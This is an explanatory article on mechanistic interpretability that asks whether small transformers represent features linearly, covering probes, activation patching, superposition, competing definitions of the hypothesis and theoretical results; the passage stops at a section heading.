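# Are Features Linearly Represented Inside the Circuits of Small Transformers?

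## How a small transformer computes and how circuits are found

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Today's language models are transformers, and researchers also train far smaller ones on single tasks such as modular addition, finding a path through a tree or completing a Sudoku grid. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its predictions are right, but nobody specifies the method it uses. Researchers have to work out that method afterwards, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In several small transformers, they have identified the intermediate quantities the network computes and the parts that compute them.

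While a transformer runs, its internal state is a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, and the numbers are called activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a quantity the network computes with corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of those vectors, and its strength is how far the vector extends along that direction. A transformer applies both linear and nonlinear operations to its vectors, and how plausible the hypothesis is depends largely on how the two kinds combine.

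### From tokens to logits

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the Sudoku model analyzed in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026), a token stands for one placement, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1, so 81 cells and nine digits give 729 placement tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a starting vector, and the network then keeps one vector for each position in the sequence.

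Each layer of the network has two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, write this for the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

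$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. In the usual arrangement the MLP takes its input after attention has made its addition. The running sum is the residual stream. Written out in full, the vector after the last layer is the embedding plus everything that every sublayer has added along the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

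At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with a vector for that token. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is too, and we can see how much each component contributed to it, apart from a rescaling described below.

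### Attention heads and MLPs

An attention sublayer consists of one or more heads that run in parallel. Leaving out small constants, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big)$$

The head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position it can attend to, usually the current one and those before it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. This query-key part determines how much the head attends to each position. The output-value part, the matrix product $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the copy to the stream.

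An attention head's query-key and output-value parts work independently, and Elhage and colleagues found a small consequence of this in one-layer language models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key part makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The output-value part then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, because it has no information about whether "in" or "at" was attending.

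An MLP computes

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron, which takes the dot product of that row with the stream and adds a constant, its bias. It then applies a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron multiplies its column of $W_2$ by the result and adds the product to the stream. There are usually several times more neurons than stream dimensions. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues has 512 neurons and 128 stream dimensions, and the Sudoku model has 3,456 and 576.

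A map is linear if doubling its input doubles its output and if the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. The steps divide as follows under this test if we ignore biases, which only shift a result by a constant.

| Step | Linear? |
|---|---|
| Embedding, and adding to the residual stream | Yes |
| Query-key dot product | In each of the two vectors taken alone (bilinear) |
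| Softmax over attention scores | No |
| Output-value product $W_O W_V$ | Yes |
| MLP input and output matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ | Yes |
| MLP activation function $\sigma$ | No |
| Normalisation | No |
| Unembedding | Yes |

Most transformers normalise each vector to a standard size before a sublayer processes it, and dividing a vector by its own size is not a linear operation. This complicates the analysis only slightly, because for any given input the division amounts to multiplying by a single number, and the rest of the normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. The softmax in the attention heads is a bigger obstacle. To deal with it, Elhage and colleagues suggest running the network once, recording where every head attends, and then running it again with those attention patterns held fixed. In a transformer without MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the input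 tokens. This is no longer true when the transformer has MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had much less success understanding those layers.

Every component takes its input from the residual stream through dot products and returns its output by adding vectors. A feature that lies along a direction suits this design well, since one row of weights is enough to detect it. But a feature doesn't have to take this form. A matrix can carry a circle from one layer to the next as easily as a line, and the nonlinear steps can then use the circle in their computations.

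### Writing and reading along a direction

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions and held $x = (4, 1, -3)$ at some position. Let the direction $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which has length 1, represent the fact that a certain row of the Sudoku grid already contains a 7. The dot product $d \cdot x$ is $2.4 + 0 - 2.4 = 0$, so the stream does not yet represent this fact.

An attention head finds the 7 and writes the feature with strength 5 by adding $5d = (3, 0, 4)$ to the stream, which becomes $(7, 1, 1)$. A neuron in a later layer has input weights $d$ and a bias of $-3$. The dot product of its weights with the stream is $4.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 5$, the strength the head wrote, and after the bias and ReLU the neuron outputs 2. Without the head's contribution, it would have output 0.

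The first coordinate went from 4 to 7 and the third from −3 to 1, but neither change means anything alone, because none of the three coordinates holds the feature by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that the network would behave the same if the whole stream were rotated along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. The coordinates inside an MLP do, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

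### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network represents in its activations. Formal definitions vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and causally influences it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Neither definition mentions directions, which is appropriate because defining features as directions would make the linear representation hypothesis true by definition.

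A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues treat it as part of the network's computational graph, where nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers, or individual features, and edges show how information flows between them. Applied to circuits, the linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the information passed along those edges.

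Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores a fourth feature there has to let some directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the name superposition to storing more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference. In the example above, suppose a second feature lies along $(0, 0, 1)$ and is present with strength 2 while the first is absent. The stream is then $(4, 1, -1)$, and the neuron that detects the 7 gets a dot product of 1.6 instead of 0. Its bias of $-3$ and the ReLU bring this back to zero, so here the nonlinear step removes the interference. When both features are present, the neuron gets 6.6 instead of 5, and no threshold corrects this error.

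### How researchers find circuits

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Single neurons and attention heads are the obvious parts, but they often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers began to look at directions in activation space. Researchers sometimes derive a proposal from the weights, by multiplying matrices to see what one component would pick up from another, and often derive it from a probe.

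A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to recover some property from them. For a yes-or-no property $f$ it has the form

$$P(f = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is this time the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is the direction the probe has found. Brinkmann and colleagues, for example, gave their model a tree as a list of edges, each one a pair of tokens, and trained a probe to identify the whole edge from the vector at its second token. The probe's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, so by then information about the first token had reached the second.

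A high probe score means that an activation encodes a property linearly, but later layers may not use that information. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the activation may encode the property in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

Finding out what a network uses requires intervening on it. In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, save some of its activations, and insert them into a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", then measuring the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". If the Rome logit falls and the Paris logit rises, the patched activations carried the identity of the landmark. The choice of inputs determines what the experiment tests. With activations from the Italian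 "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the text.

The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Replacing activations in a normal run with those from a corrupted input tests whether the original activations are necessary for the behaviour. Inserting activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that fires only if two earlier components both fire. Corrupting either earlier component breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one in a corrupted run has no effect, so a researcher who tried only that would miss both.

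A patch can replace the output of a whole layer, of one head or of one neuron. For the linear representation hypothesis the most telling version replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a single direction:

$$x' = x + (\hat{w}\cdot x_{\text{source}} - \hat{w}\cdot x)\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is a probe's direction scaled to length 1, and $x_{\text{source}}$ is the activation from the other input. Kniazev and Fijalkow use a sum of three such terms on the Sudoku model. In the three-dimensional example, patching $(7, 1, 1)$ along $d$ from an input with no 7 in the row gives back $(4, 1, -3)$, and the neuron becomes inactive. If a real network's output changes in the same way, the direction plays some causal role in producing that output.

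Circuits found by these methods rarely explain a behaviour completely. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance. Redundant components often take over when an experiment disables the main ones.

### What counts as small

The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues has six layers with one head each and 1.2 million parameters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, studies a network of 2.9 million parameters that has only one layer but was trained on ordinary text. The Sudoku model has eight layers with eight heads each, and the sizes of its matrices imply roughly 42 million weights in those layers. The largest of these models is GPT-2 small, a language model of about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is too large for anyone to have understood completely, but researchers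 know some of its circuits well. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested a new method on it in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* because earlier work had already traced how the model handles a greater-than comparison.

The smallest models are useful to study partly because their tasks are fully specified. In Sudoku, for example, a few lines of code can list the digits missing from each row of any position, so researchers have exact labels for every quantity the network might plausibly compute, which they don't have for ordinary text.

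The weights of a small transformer can also be examined exhaustively. The 2.9-million-parameter model has no normalisation, so every path through it, from token to feature to logit, is a fixed product of matrices. Writing out all of these products, with a learned dictionary of features in place of the MLP neurons, gave about 331 million explicit weights, which a computer can go through one at a time. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single head's output-value table would have about 2.5 billion entries. Training can also make circuits easier to read, but only up to a certain size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero during training, which produced unusually legible circuits, but keeping them legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained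 a challenge.

The simplicity that makes these models easier to study may also make the linear representation hypothesis look better supported than it is. A network trained only on Sudoku has far fewer features to represent than one trained on web text, so there is less pressure for their representations to overlap.

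## What the hypothesis claims and what would refute it

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in a recurrent language model's word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". A single vector seemed to stand for gender, and adding it to the vector for a male word gave roughly the vector for its female counterpart. How often this works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

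In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues turned the observation into a general claim about neural networks. They called a representation linear if every feature $f_i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the feature's current value:

$$h = x_{f_1}W_1 + x_{f_2}W_2 + \dots$$

The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, as long as the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, but the phrase does not mean the same thing in all of them.

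### All features or some

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, all the features a network uses lie along directions, and in the weak version, some do. Smith thought the evidence supported the weak version well but considered the strong one speculative, because finding many directions does not show that the network contains nothing else. Barez and colleagues word the strong version as a claim about all concepts, which is harder to satisfy because a network may have no representation of a concept that a person can name.

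In Smith's chess example, a network might always move its knights legally without any activation that represents the rule for knights, because the rule is spread over many small computations. If so, failing to find a direction for the rule would not show that the network represents it nonlinearly, because the network has no feature for the rule at all. The same can happen in a circuit when researchers expect an intermediate step that the network skips.

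The weak version has a different problem in that no result could count against it. A single linear feature is enough to prove it, and if somebody then finds a clearly nonlinear feature, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". In a later comment on the essay, Smith conceded that the evidence showed only that networks represent more than zero things along directions, and that moving from that to the essay's wording of the weak version was arguably a bit of a leap. Lee and colleagues add that evidence about one feature does not carry over to the next, even when two studies use the same word. Researchers have studied "gender" both as the difference between "king" and "queen" and as a bias in sentences about nurses, and a result about one does not settle the other.

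A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but only if someone has defined the features beforehand. Elhage and colleagues admitted that whether a representation is linear depends on how one defines the features, and that even their own examples of nonlinear representations could count as linear if one chose more exotic features.

### How the label decides the verdict

Two bits are enough to show how much depends on this choice. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, each coded as +1 or −1, so that $h = (a, b)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ reads the first bit and a probe with weights $(0, 1)$ reads the second. Now take a third property, the XOR of the bits, which is true when they differ. A linear probe for it would need numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ such that $w_1a + w_2b + c$ is positive when XOR is true and not positive when it is false.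 The two true cases require

$$w_1 - w_2 + c > 0, \qquad -w_1 + w_2 + c > 0,$$

and adding these gives $c > 0$. The two false cases require

$$w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 + c \le 0,$$

and adding these gives $c \le 0$. No such numbers exist, and the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right.

Someone who knows $a$ and the XOR of $a$ and $b$ can work out $b$, so the labels "$a$ and $b$" and "$a$ and XOR" describe the same information. Yet a researcher who used the first pair would report a fully linear representation, while one who used the second would report a nonlinear feature. The same problem arose in a transformer trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes did poorly at telling black stones from white but very well at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

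Whether a feature is linearly represented also depends on the layer. Two neurons can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$, which is 2 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. If an MLP writes this number to a third dimension of the residual stream, XOR lies along a direction from that layer on.

### One direction or a whole subspace

The word "direction" causes a separate confusion, over whether every feature must be one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In response, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had combined the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical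 sense. Olah thought the second claim was the one that matters. Most interpretability methods can adapt to features that need several dimensions, but if features do not behave linearly, researchers have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

Olah's revised definition has two conditions. The first is composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of what each contributes. The second is intensity as scaling: a stronger feature has a longer vector pointing the same way. A circle can meet both. Let a day of the week sit at angle $\theta$ in some plane and let $r$ be how strongly it is present, so that its contribution is

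$$r(\cos\theta, \sin\theta).$$

Changing $r$ moves the point along a ray from the origin, and changing the day moves it to a different ray. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a probe for "Tuesday" still detects a direction, and Olah argued that most of the older evidence from probes and steering therefore still applies. But neighbouring days have nearly parallel rays, so a probe for one responds partly to the next. Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but left it open.

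Some representations fail even this wider definition. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a token's position in layers, like an onion's. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that making a vector longer in such a representation changes which class it represents, rather than indicating more of the same class.

The scaling condition is often hard to apply to circuits for small tasks. A number in an addition problem is either 17 or not, and nothing corresponds to a stronger 17. Testing the hypothesis then depends mostly on the other condition, that features combine by adding their vectors. Olah notes that a feature meets this condition if its subspace is orthogonal or nearly orthogonal to those of the other features, though the condition doesn't strictly require this.

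### Stored, readable and usable

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the network embeds features linearly in its activations, and linear accessibility means that a linear function can recover them. When feature directions overlap, features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

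Even if a linear probe detects a feature perfectly, the next layer may not be able to use that feature easily. The usual test is whether a flat boundary separates the activations where a feature is present from those where it is absent. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) contrasts this with a stricter requirement, that a linear function plus a constant gives the feature's value with small error on every input. The difference matters when a later layer has to combine two features. Suppose each feature has a probe whose score is 0 when the feature is absent and anywhere from 0.1 to 10 when it is present. A threshold just above 0 detects each feature perfectly. But a neuron that should fire only when both are present cannot rely on the sum of the scores, because two weak features can add up to 0.2 while one strong feature alone can give 10. Weighting the scores differently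 doesn't help. If the scores instead stay within 0.2 of 0 when a feature is absent and within 0.2 of 1 when it is present, two features give at least 1.6 and one gives at most 1.4, so a threshold of 1.5 works.

### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. On their account a claim about linearity has a truth value only once somebody has named the model $M$, the location $l$ inside it, the feature $f$ and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The feature comes with a label $y_f(x)$ for each input, a loss $\ell_f$ that measures how wrong an answer is, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Writing $h_l(x)$ for the activation at $l$, the network represents the feature linearly there if

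$$\exists\, W, b: \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell_f\big(W h_l(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, some linear probe has an average loss no greater than the tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate, so a tolerance of 0.01 means the probe must be at least 99% accurate.

In the two-bit example, with all four combinations equally common, the best linear probe for XOR has an error rate of 0.25 before the MLP and 0 after it. The error rate also depends on the dataset. If the dataset contained only cases where $a = +1$, XOR would be true exactly when $b = -1$, and a linear probe could classify it perfectly even before the MLP.

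The condition covers only what Lee and colleagues call formation: the network turns its input into an activation from which a linear probe can read the feature. They treat use as a separate claim about the path from the activation to the output. The network uses the representation if a specified intervention on the activation changes the output as a change in the feature itself would. For example, a network that computed the XOR of two bits and represented it linearly, but whose output did not depend on that representation, would satisfy formation but not use.

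This definition makes a claim testable, but it does not settle some of the older disputes. Because $W$ can have several rows and the label can be a vector, a circle passes the test if the researcher chooses $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ as the label. A circle of the days of the week also passes if the labels are seven categories, because a probe can give each day a weight vector that points at that day's place on the circle, so the correct day always scores highest. Researchers therefore cannot use high accuracy on the seven categories to distinguish a circle from seven separate directions.

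The definition also doesn't say how small $\varepsilon$ should be, or how well a probe would do on labels unrelated to the network. According to Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 because a probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself. Linear probes can also miss structure. White and colleagues recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

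### Which networks count as the same

Rotating the residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, does not change what a network does. In a transformer without normalisation, the same is true for any invertible matrix $A$. Each vector $h$ in the stream becomes $Ah$, and the matrices that read from the stream absorb the inverse of $A$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from this that anyone who makes a claim about a representation should state which transformations leave the claim true, and that these have to include every transformation that leaves the network's function unchanged. Mathematicians call such a collection of reversible transformations a group.

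Two features with directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are orthogonal. If $A$ doubles the first coordinate, the directions become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The features are therefore no longer orthogonal in the second network, although it computes the same function as the first. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which linear maps preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves the number of dimensions in a feature's subspace. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, but few other maps do. Even uniform rescaling changes the size of an intervention.

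They also point out that a probe and a vector added to the stream transform differently, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. When $h$ becomes $Ah$, an added vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. For example, if $A$ doubles the first coordinate and both start as $(1, 1)$, the added vector becomes $(2, 1)$ and the probe becomes $(0.5, 1)$, so the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8.

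Applying $A$ does not affect the formation condition of Lee and colleagues, because replacing $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ gives exactly the same loss. Only nonlinear transformations would affect it. For example, replacing $(a, b)$ with $(a, ab)$ loses no information, but it makes XOR linearly readable and $b$ no longer linearly readable. A later layer's input matrix can undo $A$ but not this step, so there is good reason to count the result as a different representation.

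The objection has more force against interventions. The single-direction patch that Kniazev and Fijalkow applied to their Sudoku model uses the probe's direction both to measure the activation and to move it. With the probe $(1, 1)$, such a patch moves both coordinates equally and does not change the activation's dot product with $(1, -1)$. In the equivalent network the probe is $(0.5, 1)$, and a patch along it is equivalent to moving the original activation along $(0.25, 1)$, which does change that dot product. So the same method, applied to the same feature, makes a different intervention in each network, even though the two networks compute the same function.

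Normalisation removes most of this freedom in the residual stream. A network that divides each vector by its length would generally behave differently after an arbitrary $A$, and rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling do not affect the patch. The worry remains for models without normalisation, such as the 2.9-million-parameter language model that Anthropic studied, and inside attention heads. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that the angles between keys are not a property of the function the model computes.

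One could reply that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, even if other networks could have done the same job. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want to see the same geometry across several training runs before anyone generalises from it. That is reasonable for small transformers, which take little compute to retrain. Other researchers state which geometry they use, as Park and colleagues did with a "causal inner product", so critics can dispute that choice directly. The argument is therefore strongest when a study relies on angles, on lengths, or on adding a probe's direction to the activations. A claim only that a linear probe can read a feature needs to specify little more than the model, location, feature and data.

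### What to look for inside a circuit

When researchers know a circuit's algorithm, they can take the list of features from it, which leaves less room to adjust the labels after seeing the results. The following findings would then count for or against the hypothesis.

| Test | Counts for linearity | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A linear probe recovers a value the algorithm needs, with small error on nearly all inputs, and does much worse on control labels | A nonlinear probe recovers the value and no linear probe does, under any labelling the algorithm suggests |
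| Adding | A feature contributes the same vector whatever the other features are | The vector for one feature changes with the value of another |
| Scaling, if the feature has a strength | A longer vector means more of the same feature | A longer vector means a different value |
| Use | Changing only the component in the feature's direction or subspace changes the output as the algorithm predicts | The output does not respond as predicted (evidence against use, not formation) |
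| Dimensions | One direction is enough for both reading and intervening | The feature needs a plane or more (evidence against the one-dimensional version only) |
| Angles and lengths, if the argument relies on them | The architecture fixes them, or they recur across training runs | They vary between networks that compute the same function |

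## Why theory expects linear features, and how many can fit

There are theoretical reasons to expect linear codes, though only experiments can settle how a trained circuit stores its features. The simplest reason is the architecture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron that compares its input with a template outputs more the closer the match, so a layer produces linear codes almost by default. The next layer can read a linear code in one step, whereas other formats would take more than one. They also expect linear codes to generalise better, because whatever a later layer learns to do with a direction applies wherever that direction appears.

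These arguments rest on convenience, and Elhage and colleagues present the inefficiency of nonlinear codes as an intuition. They also give an example of a nonlinear code that a network can decode using several layers.

### What softmax does at the output

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a stronger result about the network's output. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. The text so far settles some of these concepts and leaves others open, and each possible next token corresponds to one complete setting of all of them. The network scores a token $y$ after a text $x$ with the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final vector and $g(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector. With softmax, the log of the ratio between two probabilities is then

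$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big)$$

Suppose the network has learned the same male-to-female odds for every pair of words and in every text that leaves gender open. Then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with the final vector of every such text. Any difference between these two vectors must be orthogonal to all of those final vectors. Apart from that difference, they are the same vector, so gender has a direction.

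The condition is strict, since in real text the odds of "king" over "queen" vary a good deal. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about texts that do settle the concept. If a text makes clear that the ruler is a man, the probability of "queen" should be close to zero, and the dot product above has to keep growing during training. In a simplified version of the problem, each word pair has a difference vector $v$, and training minimises

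$$e^{-w_1\cdot v} + e^{\,w_0\cdot v}$$

where $w_1$ is the final vector for a text that settles on male and $w_0$ the one for female. Gradient descent on a loss of this kind turns $v$ towards the direction that separates the two texts by the widest margin, wherever $v$ started. Every word pair faces the same $w_1$ and $w_0$, so all the difference vectors end up pointing the same way.

The proof covers one concept at a time and holds the text vectors fixed. Another theorem allows the text vectors to be trained, but it assumes that all the vectors start orthogonal and equally long. In simulations without these restrictions, with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97. The alignment in LLaMA-2, a large language model, was much weaker. The theorem is also hard to apply to the tasks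 of small transformers. A network that does modular addition has to output a number, and no natural pair of numbers differs in exactly one yes-or-no concept.

Softmax leaves the angles between directions undetermined. One can multiply the token vectors by any invertible matrix and compensate for it in the final vector, as in the residual stream of a network without normalisation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at the output one can also subtract the same vector from every token vector, because this changes every logit by the same amount and softmax cancels the change. Park and colleagues used this freedom to choose a geometry, the causal inner product, in which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. Lee and colleagues explain that in this geometry the direction that separates "king" from "queen", the probe that measures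 gender and the vector that changes gender when added all become one direction. They also report a later objection that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so orthogonal concepts are weak evidence that the geometry captures anything about meaning.

Linearity may be less arbitrary than the angles. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, a 2024 theorem shows that under certain conditions, if a linear property holds in one model, it holds in every model that produces the same output probabilities.

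### Theorems about the last layer, evidence from the middle

Jiang's and Park's theorems both start from the dot product between the final vector and the token vectors. Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems therefore apply only to the last layer, and that researchers who cite them as evidence for linear features in earlier layers claim more than the theorems prove.

The experiments add to this problem, because they tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In the Othello model, a probe for the current player's stones reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. In language models, probing for sentiment and steering it both work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. A study of six properties, including hallucination and refusal, in a 28-layer model had the most success at layer 15. Many of the nonlinear representations that Lee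 and colleagues list come from the last layer, where, according to theory, they should be least likely.

One guess is that the last layer has to use its dimensions to predict the next token, so properties that mattered earlier fade. That might explain the decline, but not why the middle layers were linear. Lee and colleagues list that question as an open problem. It matters a lot for circuits because intermediate results usually sit in the layers that the theorems don't cover.

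### A linear code for truth

A feature that is not a property of any output token needs a different explanation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a transformer with a single attention head and no MLP. Its training sequences consist of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as France, Paris, Churchill, British. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. No token marks which kind of sequence it is, but a network that detects whether the first attribute is correct can predict the second one better. When there are many possible attributes, this lowers the prediction loss by 1 bit per sequence at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$.

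In the simplified model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, the head attends equally to all tokens so far. Given a subject, the head's output-value matrix subtracts the subject's vector and adds a vector for the correct attribute. Given an attribute, it adds the vector of the subject the attribute belongs to and subtracts a vector for the attribute. These four terms cancel if the subject and attribute match, and all four remain if they don't.

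A linear probe cannot detect this cancellation directly. The activation is the sum of a term that depends on the subject $x$ and a term that depends on the attribute $y$, so the probe's score has the form $s(x) + t(y)$. Swapping the attributes of two true pairs gives two false pairs with the same total score, so no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it. A linear probe cannot compute XOR for the same reason.

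Normalisation removes the obstacle. If all the coefficients are 1 and the terms for the positions cancel, a true pair leaves only the token's own vector and its position vector at the attribute token. Each has length 1, so the total length is $\sqrt 2$. A false pair also leaves four perpendicular vectors of length 0.5, because the head averages over two tokens, and this makes the total length $\sqrt 3$. Dividing by the length gives a position coordinate of 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold between these values separates all the true pairs from the false ones. The same division makes the logits larger after a true pair, so the network predicts the second attribute with higher confidence.

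Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model with learned embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with $\rho = 0.99$. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and a linear truth code appeared abruptly after about 7,500. As predicted, probes could separate true from false after normalisation, but before it they did no better than always giving the same answer. In the simplified model the truth code forms even at $\rho = 1$, when the network never sees a false sequence, but it did not form in the trained model. Ravfogel and colleagues found that when attention can also learn in this setting, the network quickly attends only to the current token and loses the information it would need to form the code.

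A nonlinear step produces this linear code, which arose because it lowered the training loss. But in a one-layer model the code lies in the final vector, so it does not resolve the puzzle about middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues think this mechanism is probably one of several that could produce such a code.

### Frequent facts and linear relations

The training data also seem to affect which relations become linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation they fitted a single map $Ws + b$ from the subject's vector $s$ in a middle layer to the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. They measured how often an edit based on this map changed the model's answer to another one from the same relation,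 for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Such a map is a looser kind of linearity than a single direction.

The edits' success rate correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data, and less with how often either appeared at all. The success rate averaged above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

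In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. The model could therefore recall facts without a linear map that fits the whole relation, and Merullo and colleagues do not know how. Their evidence is correlational and comes from three models. If frequent co-occurrence also goes with linear representation in small transformers, linear features are more likely there, because researchers often repeat the same limited set of examples many times when training these models.

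### Packing features into fewer dimensions

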